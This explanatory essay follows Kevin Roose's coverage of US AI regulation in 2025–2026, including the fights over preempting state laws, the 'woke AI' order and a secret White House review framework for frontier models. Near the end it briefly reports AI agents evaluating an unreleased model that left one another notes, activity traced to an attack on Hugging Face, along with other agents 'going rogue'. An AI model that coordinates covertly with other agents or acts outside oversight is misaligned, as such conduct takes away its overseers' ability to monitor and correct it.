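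OpenAI was then in a lawsuit with Musk, and Calvin accused it of using the case as a pretext to intimidate its critics and suggest that Musk was behind them all. He said Encode had no funding from Musk. On Hard Fork he also denied that Mark Zuckerberg was secretly directing the group, and pointed out that some of its funding sources were public. The interview summary does not show which questions Roose asked or include any conclusion he drew.

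Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoena as an ordinary part of the Musk case. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said that sending a deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only submitted comments on harmonizing it with other standards. The company had a plausible reason to ask whether a rival in court was paying its critics. That doesn't explain why it needed all of Calvin's private communications about a state bill, when a question about Encode's donors would have been much narrower. Still, the excessive request doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten him.

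Tyler Johnston, who runs another watchdog group, The Midas Project, received a nearly identical subpoena from OpenAI, seeking his organization's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said he would gladly have told the company that he had no money from Musk if it had asked. According to Futurism, he later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover the group because of the news coverage, so the subpoena may have made his work harder, whatever OpenAI intended.

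## How has Roose responded to federal attempts to block state AI laws?

Roose has criticized the Trump administration's pressure on AI companies much more openly than its attempts to block state AI laws. In July 2025, he wrote in the Times that campaigns like the one against "woke" chatbots "are designed to intimidate." His most direct remark on blocking state laws was a question he asked Sam Altman of OpenAI a week before the Senate rejected the proposed moratorium.

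### The wish lists and the moratorium

In early 2025, technology companies sent in proposals for the AI action plan that the White House was preparing. OpenAI's requests that year included federal preemption of state AI laws. Roose and Newton went through the proposals on 21 March in Hard Fork's *A.I. Action Plans + The College Student Who Broke Job Interviews*. The episode's notes mention a breakdown of "what's on everybody's wish list" but don't include either host's opinion of the requests.

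Republicans in Congress soon added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to their budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing AI rules and put no federal rules in their place. By June, even some Republicans were growing nervous about what might go wrong, according to Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety*.

Roose asked Altman about the moratorium on 24 June 2025, at Hard Fork's first show before a live audience, in San Francisco. The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but Newton identifies Roose as the questioner in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*. Roose reminded Altman that he had asked Congress for more AI regulation two years earlier, had since called for a light touch, and now supported preemption. He asked "What changed?" and whether Altman had seen the rules people were writing and thought, "we wanted regulation,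 but not like that."

Altman told Hard Fork that he still wanted some regulation, but that a patchwork of state rules "would probably be a real mess" and make it very difficult to offer services. He had also become close to jaded about whether policymakers could keep up. If they spent three years writing a detailed law, he said, the technology would change in the meantime. He preferred an adaptable rule aimed at "the really risky capabilities."

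The complaint about a patchwork is a reason to want a federal law, but the complaint about slow lawmakers applies at least as much to Congress as to the states. If Congress blocked state laws and took years to replace them, companies would avoid the patchwork, but no rule would cover the risky capabilities that worried Altman. California legislators had already tried to make a law adaptable with SB 1047, which would have let a state board revise its compute threshold.

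Neither host pressed Altman on this, and the next question was about ChatGPT's tendency to flatter its users. Roose had noticed how far Altman's position had moved, but that is weak evidence of what Roose wanted, because an interviewer would reasonably ask a chief executive about such a change whatever he thought of preemption.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strike the moratorium from the bill. Hard Fork was on summer break. It released the second half of the live show that week and was not due to resume regular episodes until 18 July.

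### Contracts and "woke AI"

The White House published its action plan on 23 July. *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends* (Hendrix, 2025) describes the 28-page document as a proposal to achieve "global dominance" in AI through changes to government purchasing, research, infrastructure and energy. The plan also directed the Federal Trade Commission to revisit investigations that might "unduly burden AI innovation."

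Congress had just refused to forbid state AI laws when the administration's plan revived the fight with the states. Some federal funding would depend on how burdensome a state's AI regulations were, as Kevin Frazier explained on Lawfare's podcast. Unless officials defined "burdensome" narrowly, a legislature could not know in advance whether a new law would cost the state money.

Roose focused on an executive order that Trump signed the same day. In that week's column, *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, he explained that Trump had directed agencies to favor AI systems that put "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" above concepts such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The White House budget office was to write guidance on which systems qualified. The column mentions the action plan but not its provision on state laws.

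Roose compared the order to the way Republicans had long treated social media companies, with legal threats, hostile hearings and cherry-picked examples. Critics call it jawboning when officials use informal pressure like this to get private companies to do what they want. Republicans had themselves objected to jawboning in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a Supreme Court case about Democratic officials who urged platforms to take down posts on vaccines and elections. "Is that hypocritical? Sure," Roose wrote, but he thought the pressure worked. Meta had ended its fact-checking program that year, and YouTube had begun allowing more election denial in 2023.

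Roose relied mostly on experts for the legal and technical objections. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought denying companies federal money because of their chatbots' answers looked like unconstitutional jawboning. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the standard too vague for any company to meet. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, said controlling a chatbot's many subtle answers was still a leading-edge technical problem. Roose's own example of this difficulty was Grok, which Elon Musk had spent years trying to make "anti-woke." It sometimes produced antisemitic remarks and at other times sounded like a liberal.

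Officials who had worked on the order told Roose that they needed to stop developers from slanting their chatbots. Their best defense was that they were only setting a standard for contractors, since the government can usually choose what it buys. Roose thought courts might not accept the standard as neutral. But he argued that the legal question "may be beside the point," because AI companies could find it easier to give in than to risk defense contracts worth up to $200 million each.

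That is a reasonable account of how a company might behave under pressure, but not every company has given in. In 2026, a federal judge struck down the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

Roose and Newton discussed the order and the action plan on 25 July, in Hard Fork's *Trump Fights ‘Woke’ A.I. + We Hear Out Our Critics* (2025). The show notes quote the remark "this is just plainly unconstitutional" without identifying the speaker, so it can't be attributed to Roose from the notes alone. In his column, he wrote more cautiously that the pressure "may violate the First Amendment."

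### The order of December 2025

In November, Trump returned to preemption in a social media post, quoted by PBS, that called for "one federal standard" in place of 50 state regimes. He warned that China would otherwise catch up easily. Congressional Republicans began a new push on 20 November, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025). Supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which members of Congress are reluctant to vote down, but that attempt also failed.

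On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence." He gave officials ninety days to identify state laws "onerous" for AI development and set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, as NEPC's *Tomorrow's Mess* explained. He also threatened to withhold states' federal broadband money and asked for a legislative proposal that would let Congress preempt their laws.

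Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham, predicted in an article that the order would be "DOA in court," and he discussed the article with Hendrix (2025) in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. It might argue, for example, that California is regulating commerce in other states when it sets rules for a product sold nationally.

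Such a lawsuit could defeat a particular law. A federal court had already blocked one of California's laws on election deepfakes without a preemption order. But the government would have to win case by case, and defeating one badly drafted law would leave the others in force. The threat to broadband money faces a separate objection, because Congress controls federal spending and a president has limited power to attach new conditions to it.

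Bateman, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws*, concluded that the order drew even more attention to Congress. A statute could preempt state laws, which the order cannot do, but it would raise its own difficulties. Preemption proposals often spare "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws not written specifically for AI, such as the ordinary rules on fraud or negligence. LawAI found little case law to show what that phrase would mean for AI, and expected it to remain unclear for years. Even if Congress preempted state AI laws, companies could still be unsure which other state laws applied to them.

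The funding threat could work even if the legal theory failed. A guest on WNYC's *Trump's Effort to Ban State AI Laws* estimated from memory that about $50 billion in rural broadband money was at stake and called it a lifeline for many smaller and Republican-led states. Legislators in such a state might drop an AI bill rather than wait for a court to protect their funding. Roose had made the same argument in July, but about AI companies and their contracts rather than states.

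Hard Fork's main segments that month were about other subjects. The 12 December episode, released the day after Trump signed the order, covered Australia's social media ban for children and AI's use of water, according to an episode list. The following week's episode, *Why Roomba Died + Tech Predictions for 2026* (2025), covered the bankruptcy of the company that made Roomba vacuums and the hosts' predictions for the new year.

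### One national rule or fifty

The best argument for a national rule is that a frontier model is the same product everywhere. A developer can't easily train one version for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state may set the rule for the whole country, even though people elsewhere didn't vote for its legislators. Fifty sets of paperwork would also be harder on a startup than on Google. But the burden depends on how much the laws differ. If several states require a developer to publish a safety framework, one document might satisfy most of them.

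The states' best argument is that Congress has not written the national rule. In a clip that WNYC played, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican who had proposed his own AI bill of rights, complained that Trump's plan was "putting every state in handcuffs." When people told him Congress could set a standard, he asked how well that had worked out. His objection was part of a wider split between Silicon Valley Republicans and the party's populists, which Frazier and two colleagues discussed on Lawfare's *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order*.

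AI companies and their investors were divided as well. In the 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat, political groups tied to OpenAI's investors spent heavily against Alex Bores, a supporter of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. One advertisement warned that laws like it would produce a "chaotic patchwork" and stifle innovation. Groups with ties to OpenAI or Anthropic spent a total of more than $15 million for and against him, according to WYSU (2026), which described the race as part of a proxy war over federal AI regulation.

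Roose's remarks don't put him firmly on either side. When he questioned Altman, he was skeptical of a company that had asked for regulation and then for relief from state rules. In 2023 he expected little from Congress, and in March 2025 he wrote that no level of government had a realistic plan for AI. Someone with both views has good reason to distrust a moratorium with no federal law behind it, but might also doubt that the states would do better, and might welcome preemption if Congress passed a serious safety law along with it.

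State legislators acted on AI before Washington settled the matter. In 2026, the California legislature passed SB 813, a bill on independent organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, according to CSIS. In Congress, a bipartisan group proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would place oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. The bill had not become law as of August 2026.

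### The secret rules

The administration became more interested in AI safety in the spring of 2026. On 15 May, in Hard Fork's *A.I. Safety Is So Back + Mythos Mayhem with Nikesh Arora*, the hosts discussed why it seemed to be "changing its tune," a phrase from the episode notes. The notes list a Times report that the White House was considering vetting AI models before release. Newton's warning after the 2024 election that Trump might one day step in now looked wiser than Roose's gut reaction.

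In June, Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. They presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August, and the companies that attended agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) pieced together the main provisions from sources and press reports.

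A developer could give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, in as close to its finished form as possible. Officials from several agencies would examine it in a high-security environment and keep detailed access logs. The framework reportedly applied to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that presented national security risks, but one of Nolan's sources said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using tests that the government could keep classified.

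Roose had approved of Biden's order, which set a public compute threshold and made reporting mandatory but did not ask companies to hand over their models. Trump's framework gave officials a better look at models, but only if developers volunteered them. Outsiders could estimate which models Biden's rule covered, but they had no comparable way to check who was subject to Trump's.

Nolan reported criticism from several sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors enforceable federal rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had also attacked Biden's order, thought this one might be "far more arbitrary and burdensome." Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public.

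Smaller companies also worried that customers would prefer models the government appeared to have approved. The framework seemed to exempt models with public weights, which spared their developers a review but also left out the Chinese releases that most worried Washington.

The reviews were also poorly timed. OpenAI's researchers traced the attack on Hugging Face to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving one another notes. A government review of a nearly finished model would come too late to catch behavior like that. The framework would reportedly limit employees' access during the review, which might reduce the danger for a few weeks but not during the months of testing beforehand.

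Hard Fork discussed the framework on 7 August. The episode's title, as given in CNAS's *The White House’s Secret AI Rules + the State of Model Alignment* (2026), emphasizes the secrecy, but the title is the show's and not a statement by Roose. The guest was Chris Painter, president of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. He came on to discuss how to control models after new reports of agents going rogue.

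Roose's column on "woke AI" suggests what might have bothered him about the framework. In it, he objected that nobody could say exactly what a "neutral" chatbot was, and the terms in the new rules were also vague. He also worried that companies would yield to officials who could take away their business, and a company that depends on government contracts may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. But in 2025 officials wanted to influence chatbots' political answers, while in 2026 they were looking for national security risks, which Roose takes seriously. He could reasonably have welcomed the testing while disliking the secrecy.

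Roose and Newton were still discussing the administration's refusal to regulate in their last Hard Fork episode, in September. They returned to the government's response to misbehaving agents in the first episode of Machine Gods, in October.

### After the midterms

On 6 November, three days after Democrats swept the midterms, Roose and Newton discussed on NPR's *All Things Considered* how the elections could affect AI development. NPR's summary of the segment, *What the midterms could change about AI Policy* (Roose and Newton, 2026), attributes no prediction to either man. A majority in one chamber is enough to stop a preemption bill, but a federal safety law would need to pass both chambers and get either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

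Two weeks later, Roose talked with David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, about the year in AI. The description of The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* lists rogue agents, fears of job loss and extinction, and Anthropic's stock market debut. It emphasizes the political backlash against data centers, which had become important in the midterms. It does not mention the fight over state AI laws.
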